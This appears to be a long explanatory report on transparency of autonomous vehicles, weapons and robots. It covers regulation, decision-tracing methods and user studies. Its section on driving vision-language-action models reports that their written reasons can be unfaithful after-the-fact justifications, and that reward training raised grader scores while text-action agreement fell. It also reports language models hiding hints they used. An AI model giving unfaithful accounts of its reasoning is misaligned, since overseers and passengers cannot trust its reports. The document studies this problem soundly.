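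Regulation 157 is mainly about whether the person or the machine was in charge, since they share the driving. The car has to show the driver whether the system is on and warn her when she must take over. Its recorder logs each activation and deactivation, each request to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures. After a crash, an investigator can use this record to find out whether the driver or the car was driving. This may decide whom an injured person should sue, but it leaves open the larger question of why the car did what it did. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the research organisation TRL, gives such recorders the broader purpose of helping people assess safety and work out what caused an incident, for which they need to hold more data.

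In June 2026 the World Forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. A UN Regulation is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. A Global Technical Regulation is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

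The UN Regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected this to happen in roughly a month. The regulation was still a draft, provisionally numbered 185, in a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

Both texts ask for a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to officials who reported on the drafts in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes how this works in the draft technical regulation. The manufacturer defines the roads, weather and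 traffic for which it built the system, identifies the hazards, and shows through simulation, track tests and road tests that it has dealt with them. Auditors check the manufacturer's procedures. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

A safety case shows a regulator the manufacturer's reasoning rather than the car's. A good one would explain why the company believes its car reliably detects pedestrians at dusk, and a regulator could challenge a weak step in that argument. It wouldn't explain why a particular car failed to detect a particular pedestrian. But if a court let a victim's relatives read the safety case, they would learn more from it than from the car's log about why the company put a flawed car on the road.

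The draft gives users very little information. Sidley quotes a requirement that the system give "immediate feedback" on whether an attempt to activate it has succeeded. This could keep a driver from letting go of the wheel too early, but it does not explain the system's decisions. A drafting proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would also let people see on the vehicle's display when the system was switched on or off, if the vehicle has controls for manual driving.

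Investigators get more information, because the manufacturer has to supply the recorder's data in a standard format and explain how to interpret them. A correction to the draft UN Regulation from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. An investigator could then see whether the cyclist was in plain view, which the EU's list of events can't show. The images still wouldn't show how the software interpreted the scene.

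### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for each self-driving vehicle that the government authorises. The vehicle must drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The Act also restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. This may help passengers more than a display of the car's goals, because buyers often form their first idea of a car from its advertising.

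In Britain, a person injured by a self-driving car can get compensation without proving what went wrong in its software. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This leaves the insurer to argue with the carmaker over the data, which insurers are better able to do than injured people.

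The 2024 Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent new ones, not to assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. Companies commit an offence if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they should have provided, and the penalties are higher if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Much of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

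The United States has no comparable national law on automated driving. Sidley notes that the new UN text doesn't bind the country automatically and thinks American regulators will almost certainly not copy it into law. The most important national transparency rule is an order to report crashes, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision.

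Companies have to report a crash if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the system switched off just before impact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, including those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. They report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly.

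The agency publishes the reports as data tables, where anyone can look up a crash's location, road conditions, speed and injuries. But companies may claim confidentiality for the written account of what happened, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was built for. Those three entries may be blacked out even for a victim looking up her own crash. The agency can still read them and can demand more information. Before a ride, a passenger can learn from the order only what she can infer from the operating company's crash record.

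### IEEE 7001

Unlike these laws, IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is. It is the published version of the standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft. An assessor gives the system a separate rating, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of the draft's five stakeholder groups. A buyer or regulator can also use the scale to specify the level that a new system must reach for each group.

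For users, the levels in the draft are as follows:

1. The user has a manual with general principles and examples of how the system will behave.
2. She can also practise with interactive training material.
3. She can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer.
4. She can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously, adapting the explanation to what she needs to know.

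Suppose an assessor rates Ana's car. It came with a good manual, and the carmaker's website has a simulator where owners can practice ordinary trips. The screen shows "Slowing: school", but Ana can't ask the car anything. The car gets a 2 for users. Nothing on the outside shows that it is driving itself, so it gets a 0 for bystanders. The maker gave its certifier a specification and test results but kept back the source code and training data, so the rating for certifiers is above 0 and well below 5. The recorder stores events and times but few reasons, so the rating for investigators is also between 0 and 5. Lawyers and expert witnesses will depend largely on what the investigators find.

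The standard's best feature is that it rates transparency separately for each group. An average would hide a 0 for one group, and detailed documentation given to certifiers doesn't help a pedestrian. The separate ratings also show how uneven the law is. An EU vehicle that met only the legal minimum would rate much higher for certifiers than for passengers, because the rules require a manual but don't require the vehicle to explain why it acted as it did.

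But a high rating doesn't guarantee understanding. If the carmaker added a button that answered Ana's question with "because of the school", the car could reach level 3, but she would still believe that it watches for children. The answer would be honest and relevant to the cause, as the draft requires. Level 4 would serve her better, because she could ask what the car would do on a Saturday.

### Weapons

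Weapons law has no equivalent of type approval by an independent authority. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would break international law, but each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The Protocol also recognises the right of families to know what happened to their relatives, but this falls well short of the reasons that Sparrow thinks relatives of the dead are entitled to.

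The best-known national rule on autonomy in weapons is the United States Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon's interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. Developers must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, and some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials both before development and before use.

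The directive requires trained operators to understand the weapon's controls and state, but not why it picks each target. The crew of a close-in weapon system could meet that standard with the limited knowledge that Wood thinks sufficient. For weapons that use artificial intelligence, the revised directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI. Under these principles, the relevant personnel need an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The department can use its own auditors, though, and neither outside inquiries nor victims gain a right of access.

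The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that goes beyond this. In May 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies may use them. It also wants humans to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

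The first proposal concerns a weapon's effects, so it would not ban a weapon merely because no one can interpret its neural network. A commander needs to be able to foresee what will happen if she launches the weapon in a particular place. Good predictions alone may not meet the further requirement that effects can be "explained", since an army might know from tests that a weapon hits the wrong target once in a thousand attacks but not know why it did so in a particular attack. How strict the proposal is depends largely on the word "sufficiently", which the Red Cross leaves states to define.

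States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and cannot transfer accountability to machines. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty, and to report to the review conference in November 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations on autonomous weapons, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

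The review conference will meet from 16 to 20 November. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single military power could block any duty to understand, predict or explain a weapon's effects. A majority of states could then negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it would bind only the states that joined.

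## How a machine's decision process is shown, and how to test whether the account is true

A legal duty to describe how a machine "actually" reached a decision helps people only if someone can produce the description and check it. How hard this is depends on how the machine decides. A robot that follows a written plan can log each step, and engineers can rerun a driving planner's decision with something changed. Large neural networks are the hardest case. Some developers now train driving networks to write out reasons before they act, but these may not be the real reasons.

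### Tracing a reactive plan

R5, the small tracked robot from the display experiments, searches a space for humans. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, describe the six goals in its reactive plan, which they call drives. From highest priority to lowest, they are:

1. **Sleep** shuts the robot down for a fixed time to save its battery. It triggers only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over a sleeping robot in the middle of the floor. Its priority starts very low and rises steadily until the robot has slept.
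2. **Protect Motors** triggers when the motors draw too much current, for example because the robot is stuck. The robot stops, signals for help and waits.
3. **Moving So Look** triggers when the robot is moving but its head isn't scanning for obstacles, and starts the scan.
4. **Detect Human** triggers when three things are true: the robot has travelled a certain distance since it last confirmed a human, there is an obstacle close ahead, and its heat sensor picks up something that could be a person. The robot then moves about and shows coloured lights to get the person to walk around in front of it, which keeps setting off the sensor.
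5. **Emergency Avoid** triggers when infrared sensors at the robot's corners detect a nearby obstacle. The robot backs up a little and turns towards the clearer side.
6. **Roam** triggers whenever the robot isn't asleep. The robot drives around, steering away from obstacles ahead.

The planner runs the drive with the highest priority among those whose triggers are met, and it can interrupt a drive to start a more important one. Roam's trigger is almost always met, so the robot roams when it has nothing more urgent to do.

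Suppose R5 roams up to a woman who is standing still. Its corner sensors pick up her shoes, which triggers Emergency Avoid. Its heat sensor also responds to her, and the robot has travelled far enough since it last confirmed a human, so Detect Human triggers too. Detect Human has the higher priority, so the robot shows its lights instead of backing away. Sleep can't take over, however high its priority has risen, because the plan blocks it while the robot is confirming a human. A minute later the robot might meet the same woman in the same spot and back away, because it hasn't yet travelled far enough to look for a human again. A trace of the plan would show her the reason for the change, which she might otherwise take for dislike.

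The trace comes from Instinct, the software that runs the plan. Whenever Instinct runs part of the plan, it reports whether that part is in progress, has succeeded, has failed or has hit an error. It also reports what the sensors detect. The robot sends these reports, timestamped in milliseconds, over WiFi to a server that saves them in a log.

A program called ABOD3 draws a robot's plan as a tree and shows which parts are active, using either a log or a live feed from the robot. A reactive planner may call parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, too fast for anyone to follow as text. ABOD3 therefore makes each part flash when the planner calls it, glow according to how often it is called, and gradually dim when the calls stop (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*). A programmer can replay a log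 next to a video of the robot to look for a fault. For untrained onlookers, ABOD3 can hide the lower branches and show only the main drives.

This kind of trace is about as faithful as an account can be, because the program that chooses the action also writes the log. Engineers can check it by covering the corner sensors and seeing whether Emergency Avoid disappears from both the log and the robot's behaviour. The labels can still mislead people. Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that the heat sensor can't distinguish a human from an animal, so "Detect Human" would also light up for a dog.

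### Rerunning a decision with something removed

Many driving planners have no list of triggers. They compare possible routes and weigh travel time, comfort and the risk of a collision all at once. To find out what mattered, engineers can ask a counterfactual question: would the car have done the same thing if a certain factor had been absent? They remove the factor from a simulation, rerun the decision many times and compare the results. A simple measure of the factor's effect is:

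P(action | factor present) − P(action | factor removed)

The first term is how often the car takes the action when the factor is present, and the second is how often it does so when engineers have removed only that factor. A result near 1 means the car acted because of the factor, and a result near 0 means removing it made little difference. A negative result means the factor made the action less likely.

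For example, suppose engineers want to know why Ana's car slows outside the school. (These numbers are invented.) In 100 reruns of an ordinary weekday morning, the car slows 96 times. Without the children it still slows 95 times, so their effect is 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01. The engineers then put the children back and delete the lower speed limit from the map. The car slows only 11 times, perhaps because a child sometimes steps towards the road, so the effect of the speed limit on the map is 0.96 − 0.11 = 0.85. These two tests are enough to show that Ana was wrong about why her car slows.

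The measure fails when an action has two sufficient causes. If a red light and a pedestrian on the crossing would each have stopped the car, it still stops when either one is removed, so both score 0. Engineers have to remove both at once to see that they mattered.

It can also miss things a passenger would want to know about. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about recorded drives, sorts what is visible in a scene into three groups. A green light is "active" if the car would have moved differently without it. A pedestrian waiting beside the crossing is "dormant" if she doesn't affect the car now but could within half a second by stepping into the road. A parked car that couldn't plausibly affect anything is a "distractor". The pedestrian and the parked car would both score 0, but a passenger who wants to predict what their own car will do next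 needs to know about the pedestrian.

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method called CEMA that turns reruns into answers for passengers. In one of their scenarios, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA works out an answer in three steps:

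1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which the scene could have continued. The other vehicles' destinations and paths vary according to how likely the planner thinks they are, and the self-driving car changes lanes in some of the simulations but not in others.
3. It compares the simulations in which the car changed lanes with those in which it didn't.

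CEMA uses the comparison to find two kinds of reason. To find the car's purpose, it takes the planner's average scores for things such as travel time and collisions in the simulations with a lane change, and subtracts the averages in those without one. Travel time differs most, so its explanation is that changing lanes gets the car to its destination sooner. To find the outside cause, CEMA uses logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to weight each feature of the other vehicles' behaviour by how well it predicts a lane change. The resulting explanation is that the vehicle in front will be slower than the passenger's car.

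CEMA varies the whole scene rather than removing one factor at a time, and looks for features that tend to go with the action. This makes it practical in traffic, where one vehicle's behaviour affects all the others, but it also makes it harder to separate causes that usually occur together. If the vehicle in front nearly always brakes because it is about to turn, the method gives little basis for judging how much the braking and the turn each contributed to the action.

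In four simulated scenarios, CEMA found causes that matched explanations written by experts. It still did so when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from, most of them irrelevant. This is good evidence but not fully independent, because the expert explanations come from the paper that introduced the planner, and two of that paper's authors also worked on CEMA. The researchers also had 200 people rate explanations, and CEMA's scored at least as well as the best ones written by other participants. However, the raters had only seen animations of the traffic, so they could judge whether an explanation was clear and plausible but not whether it accurately described how the planner made its decision.

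CEMA's explanations are also limited to causes that its designers put on its list of features. The list in this study covers how vehicles move, such as whether they speed up, stop or turn. It doesn't include a speed limit stored in a map, so CEMA's explanations would never have shown Ana why her car slows down.

### Why a trained network has no plan to display

R5's designers wrote its plan, giving each part a name and a purpose. An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into a path for the car, and nobody writes its rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's paths resemble those of human drivers. Many of the same weights help the car both brake for a cyclist and keep its lane on an empty road. Engineers can display what each part of the network is doing, but they see many unlabeled numbers and usually no single part that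 means "stop for pedestrians".

They can still remove the cyclist from the images and rerun the network, since this test requires only the network's inputs and outputs. But the test takes time and doesn't give a passenger an explanation during the ride. A vision-language-action model seems to solve this problem. It takes in camera images, describes them in text and produces a path. The text might say that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing.

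*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a prominent self-driving model that gives reasons for its decisions. A language model receives images and the car's recent movements, then writes a short "chain of causation" linking a driving decision to its causes. A second component plans the car's path for about the next six seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this component has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images and the car's movements as well as the reasoning. It could therefore plan a good path from the images while making little use of the written reasoning.

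The origin of the training text is another reason for doubt. NVIDIA had people and other AI models, including GPT-5, write explanations for clips of recorded drives. These annotators had to identify possible causes in the two seconds before a decision, then determine the decision from what the car did next. These rules prevent some bad explanations, such as those that cite events that hadn't happened yet. But the explanations are an observer's account of why a car moved as it did. A network trained to imitate them learns what a good explanation of driving sounds like, which doesn't guarantee that it will report its own reasons.

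*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write out their reasoning, warns that in some of them the car's path doesn't depend on the text. The model produces both from the same analysis of the images, and the text may only justify the path after the fact.

Writing out its reasons can still improve a model's driving. On difficult scenes, a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained to write reasons predicted the recorded path about 12% more accurately than a version that only produced paths. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) therefore distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. When people evaluated the reasoning of an advanced driving model, better reasoning did not consistently come with better paths.

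### Testing whether the text and the path agree

The easiest test is to check whether the car does what the text says. NVIDIA used a program that worked out from the text how the car should move and compared this with the planned path. A small version of Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.62 out of 1 for consistency after training on the written examples. NVIDIA then trained it further by rewarding explanations that another AI model graded highly against reference explanations. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the explanations matched the planned path less well, with consistency falling to 0.53.

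When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency, the score rose to 0.85 and the explanations kept their high grade. So developers can train a model to make its text and path agree, but agreement doesn't make the text faithful. If Ana's car wrote "slowing for the children" and slowed down, it would pass a consistency test every weekday morning, even if the children weren't the reason it slowed.

A stricter test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models: AutoVLA, ORION, a version of Alpamayo-R1 without the extra reward training, and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, which had such training. They left the images alone and edited what each model had written, either deleting the text or rewriting the decision, for instance by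 changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how far the path moved and subtracted how far it moved when they reworded the text without changing its meaning.

For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. In the table, 100% would mean that an edit moved the path as far as blanking the cameras did. The last column comes from a separate test, without edits, that checked whether the car ended up on the side its text had announced.

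| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | about 0% | too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

The ORION figures come from a different set of drives, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, the models differ. AutoVLA's path usually matches its text, but deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length affects the path more than changing the text's meaning does. Comparing only the text with the path would therefore make the text seem much more faithful than it is.

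Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its text clearly changes its path, but when its text says it will move left or right, the path ends on that side less than half the time. This may be partly because Manalu and colleagues measured direction by where the path ended. A car that moves left around a parked lorry and then returns to its lane may end up to the right of where it started if the road bends right. This problem is smaller for turns at junctions, which may be why AutoVLA did so much better. In one set of drives, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about seven metres apart, compared with one centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5.

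A weak response to edited text isn't always a fault. If someone changes a model's text to say the road is clear when a pedestrian is standing in it, the model should rely on its cameras. If a car's path depended completely on its text, the text would be a more faithful explanation, but one wrong sentence could make the car hit someone. Developers may therefore have to give up some faithfulness for safety, or add a check that stops the car when the text contradicts the camera images.

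Manalu and colleagues also changed the images instead of the text. They found scenes in which a model's text gave an object as a reason for its decision, edited the object out of the camera images and ran the model again. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which shows that the models weren't just producing stock phrases. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed almost the same.

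Similar problems affect language models that don't drive. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that models often used a hint to choose their answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Manalu and colleagues note later warnings that a model's failure to mention one influence doesn't prove that all its reasoning is unfaithful.

CausalDriveBench tests whether models understand the causes in a scene. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which objects mattered and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly weren't reliably better at planning a path for the changed scene. A correct answer therefore isn't enough to show that a car will act on it, though with so few models, a moderate relationship between answering and planning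 could easily go unnoticed.

People can run these tests without understanding the network's weights. A regulator could ask a carmaker to remove the causes that appear most often in its car's explanations and report how often the car's behaviour changes. If the explanation is that the car is slowing for children, but it slows just as much without them, the explanation is false.

### Assistants that are not part of the driving system

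Some explanations come from a program separate from the driving system. In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) discusses talking assistants that appear as characters inside a car. NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already offer them, mostly to control features such as music and navigation. Hardin expects them to take on more driving-related functions and worries that passengers will mistake them for the system that drives the car.

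Hardin describes three degrees of connection between a car's assistant and its driving system. A completely separate assistant can only watch what the car does and guess why, as another passenger would. A partly connected one receives some information from the driving system, such as which parts of an image influenced it most. A fully integrated one would be part of the driving system. Most of the assistants that researchers have studied are separate, although some exchange information with the driving system. Many of the assistants studied still speak as if they were the car.

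A separate assistant also has no access to the driving system's confidence level, so its explanations may sound certain when the car is close to making a mistake. Hardin fears that passengers will rely too much on such an assistant and feel betrayed if they discover that its explanations were only guesses. His position paper presents no experiment of his own to show that passengers react this way, but it proposes one in which some participants would learn during a drive how closely the assistant is connected to the car. Experiments with passengers have already tested how wrong explanations affect trust.

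Fully integrating the assistant with the driving system would make accurate answers more likely, but it could also let passengers influence the driving. In Hardin's example, a passenger complains that the car is too cautious, and the assistant responds by making it cut off other traffic. Letting information flow only from the driving system to the assistant would avoid this. The assistant could then report the system's real reasons when they are available, and otherwise say that it is guessing.

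If Ana asked a separate assistant why her car had slowed down, the assistant would see a school, a crowded pavement and a falling speed, and would probably tell her that the car was watching out for the children. Ana already believed this, and the assistant would have reached the same wrong conclusion from the same evidence, but she would probably take its answer as confirmation from the car itself.

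## Experiments with robots that display or explain their decisions

A true account of a machine's decision can still leave people with the wrong idea of the machine, so researchers need experiments to find out whether such accounts help. Many experiments have used small, slow robots, which are cheap, safe and often simple enough for researchers to mark people's answers about them right or wrong. People who saw or heard a robot's decisions usually understood the robot better than people who did not, but often still did not understand it well. It is much less clear whether the robot also seemed less human to them.

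### R5 with and without its display

In 2017 Wortham and colleagues published two experiments with R5, the tracked robot that looks for humans. In the first, 45 people watched a five-minute online video of R5 moving around a pen and meeting a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also included the ABOD3 display of the robot's drives. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the display during some periods and was off during others.

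Everyone then answered questions about what the robot was doing and why, and one researcher marked the answers without knowing which group each person was in. Participants also said whether they understood the robot's objective and whether they believed it was thinking, and rated its intelligence.

| Measure | Video only | Video with display | Real robot only | Real robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
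| Mental model accuracy (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display improved accuracy in both experiments, and chance alone would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 for the real robot at the science centre). The standard deviation within a group was about 1.8 points, and the display raised scores by about 0.86 standard deviations for the video and 0.91 for the real robot. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. A randomly chosen person who had seen the display would score higher than a randomly chosen person who had not roughly three times out of four.

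The display helped some people much more than others, since scores varied more among those who saw it. Many still misunderstood the robot. People with degrees in science or engineering guessed that R5 was making a 3D map of the area or looking for certain colours. The display highlighted "Sleep" when the robot stood still with its lights out, but only one person who watched the video with the display worked out that the robot had stopped to sleep. For the science centre, Wortham and colleagues reworded the question to mention the lights going out, and six visitors got it right.

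The groups were small, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.5 standard deviations. The researchers didn't assign people to groups individually at random. They matched the video groups on factors such as gender and programming experience, but at the science centre, visitors' groups depended on when they came. Visitors who saw the display were eight years younger on average, and nine of those 27 had a science or engineering degree, compared with five of the other 28. A second marker would also have been useful, because answers that repeated labels from the display could have revealed the writer's group.

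The maximum score at the science centre is unclear. The video scores are out of 6 because they leave out the question about why the robot stopped. At the science centre, Wortham and colleagues counted a reworded version of that question, so the maximum should have been 8, but they still report it as 6. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, who answered the same questions. But it does affect the estimate of how well people understood the robot, because 3.52 is 59% of 6 and only 44% of 8. In his 2018 thesis, Wortham reports that average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of his experiments. If that figure comes from the science centre, it may be too high.

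A more serious problem is that the display came close to giving away the answers. One question was why the robot's lights flashed, and the words "Detect Human" lit up on the screen while they were flashing. Visitors to the science centre could also keep watching the robot while they filled in the questionnaire. The experiments are therefore good evidence that untrained people can learn something from such a display in a few minutes, but not that they could predict what R5 would do in a new situation with the display off. The researchers could have tested this by asking what R5 would do if it met the same person again a minute later.

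### Talking robots and a bee costume

A display doesn't help someone who can't look at a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot speak its decisions aloud instead, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display did. Speech had no significant effect on people's emotional response to the robot.

Wortham's thesis includes online experiments with larger and more international samples, in which displays and speech also improved accuracy. The talking robot increased viewers' confidence more than their understanding. Their average accuracy was below 60%, so many of them were probably confident about a partly wrong model of the robot.

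Wortham also put a simple bee-like cover on the robot. People found the bee more intelligent and more likeable than the uncovered robot, even though the two behaved almost identically. They also understood the bee better, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover seemed to draw attention away from the display, which improved understanding less than it did for the uncovered robot. So a display that works well on a bare prototype may work less well once the robot has a friendly body.

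### Working out what went wrong

People need a good mental model most when a robot fails, because they have to decide what to do next. In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could explain a robot's failures. They showed 122 people videos of someone teaching a robot the names of objects. The robot recognised objects only by a printed marker similar to a QR code, understood only certain phrases and needed the steps in a fixed order. In each of three videos, the teacher broke one of these rules, for instance by saying "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup". The robot then announced that something had gone wrong, and viewers had to explain why.

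Some viewers first watched an instruction video about the robot's hardware and software. The video's makers avoided human terms such as "hear", and said instead that the microphone "is used to process speech input". Others saw a live display next to the robot, showing its camera images, the words it had recognised and an icon for its current state. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

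Viewers who got both the instruction and the display explained significantly more failures than each of the other groups. Neither the instruction nor the display clearly helped on its own. Viewers who had only the display did slightly worse on two of the three failures than those who had neither, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with the R5 experiments, in which an unexplained display was enough to improve people's scores. But R5's display named the robot's goals in ordinary words, whereas Hindemith's viewers had to follow several panels at once and work out what the colours and icons meant. They also had to say which of the robot's rules someone had just broken, which is harder than saying that a robot is looking for people. A passenger would probably need some training before she could diagnose a self-driving car's mistake from a complicated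 display.

Letting people ask a robot questions may also help them understand it. Ramaraj's *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification* summarises an experiment in which 64 people tried to identify why a simulated robot had failed in 12 different scenarios. They did so more accurately when they could question the robot, with or without a visual display, than when they had no help. Their mental models improved but were still inaccurate. People can ask about exactly what confuses them, but someone who is sure that their car slows for children might never think to ask whether it does.

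### Teaching people how a robot works

In these experiments people only had to describe or explain a robot. *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) tested whether knowing how a robot makes decisions helps people work with it. Its 81 participants had half an hour to teach a simulated robot where three regions of an apartment were, such as the kitchen. A participant moved a figure representing herself into the robot's view and typed a command that made the robot follow her. She then led it to the kitchen and typed a second command to tell it they had arrived.

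The robot's control system resembled R5's plan. It was a set of behaviours, each of which could start only when its conditions were met, and the robot carried out one behaviour at a time. All participants watched a video of more than eight minutes explaining this. About half then followed a tutorial in which they put together the robot's behaviours themselves by filling in forms. Independently of this, about half of all participants saw a live display of the active behaviours while they taught the robot.

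Afterwards everyone took a multiple-choice test on the control system. People who had put together the behaviours scored significantly higher, but the live display made no significant difference. Those who had neither aid got about 39% of the answers right, and those who had both got about 52%. Each question had three options, so guessing would have produced about 33%, and people had evidently learned very little from the video alone.

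People who had only the live display did best at teaching the robot. Of these 21 people, 17 taught it all three regions in time, compared with 13 of the 20 who had neither aid and 12 of the 20 in each of the two groups that had done the tutorial. So the tutorial didn't make people better at the task, even though it improved their test scores. The display may have helped people teach the robot, though it didn't improve their scores. With about 20 people in each group, that apparent benefit could easily be chance.

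Hindemith and colleagues conclude that knowing the control system makes people better at working with the robot, because participants who succeeded had higher test scores. But they took the test after the task. Participants who had taught the robot three regions had seen its behaviours start and finish many times, so success could have improved their scores. People who are good at learning unfamiliar software would probably do well at both. The tutorial provides better evidence, since the researchers decided who took it, and it didn't increase success.

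The tutorial itself may have caused this. Many of its users took too long over the forms or never finished them, and of the 18 people who failed to teach the robot even one region, 14 had been in the tutorial groups. The tutorial also mainly improved users' knowledge of what a behaviour is. It did not significantly improve their knowledge of when a behaviour could start or how the robot chose between behaviours, which the people who succeeded at the task knew more about. A common mistake was to get the robot to follow and then never give the second command. To avoid this, people needed to know only that the robot was waiting for a command.

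### Actual and felt understanding

The R5 experiments suggest that people are poor judges of how well they understand a robot. In the online video experiment, viewers who saw the display scored much higher for accuracy than those who didn't, but were hardly more likely to say that they understood the robot's objective. At the science centre, the display improved accuracy by about the same amount, but raised the share of people who said they understood from 50% to 89%. If the researchers had only asked people whether they understood, they would have concluded that the display worked at the science centre but failed online.

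*Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment with a simulated robot. A neural network drove the robot around furniture and other obstacles, so there was no written plan to display. The researchers instead calculated how strongly a small change in each distance the robot measured would have changed its speed. They then outlined each object in white, with thicker lines for objects that affected the speed more. A second display showed the robot's laser beams, which turned from green to red where they hit something.

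The 24 participants saw the robot with the outlines, with the beams, with both and with neither. In each trial the robot drove for three seconds and then stopped, and the participant ranked five objects by how important they were to the robot. Five objects make ten pairs. The researchers scored the rankings with a measure called Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 10

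A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The outlines raised the average score only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.52, which is like going from about 7.1 correctly ordered pairs out of ten to 7.6. People did fairly well without an explanation, probably because they guessed that the robot gave most weight to objects close by or in its way. In an experiment without a comparison group, 7.6 correct pairs out of ten might look like a success for the outlines.

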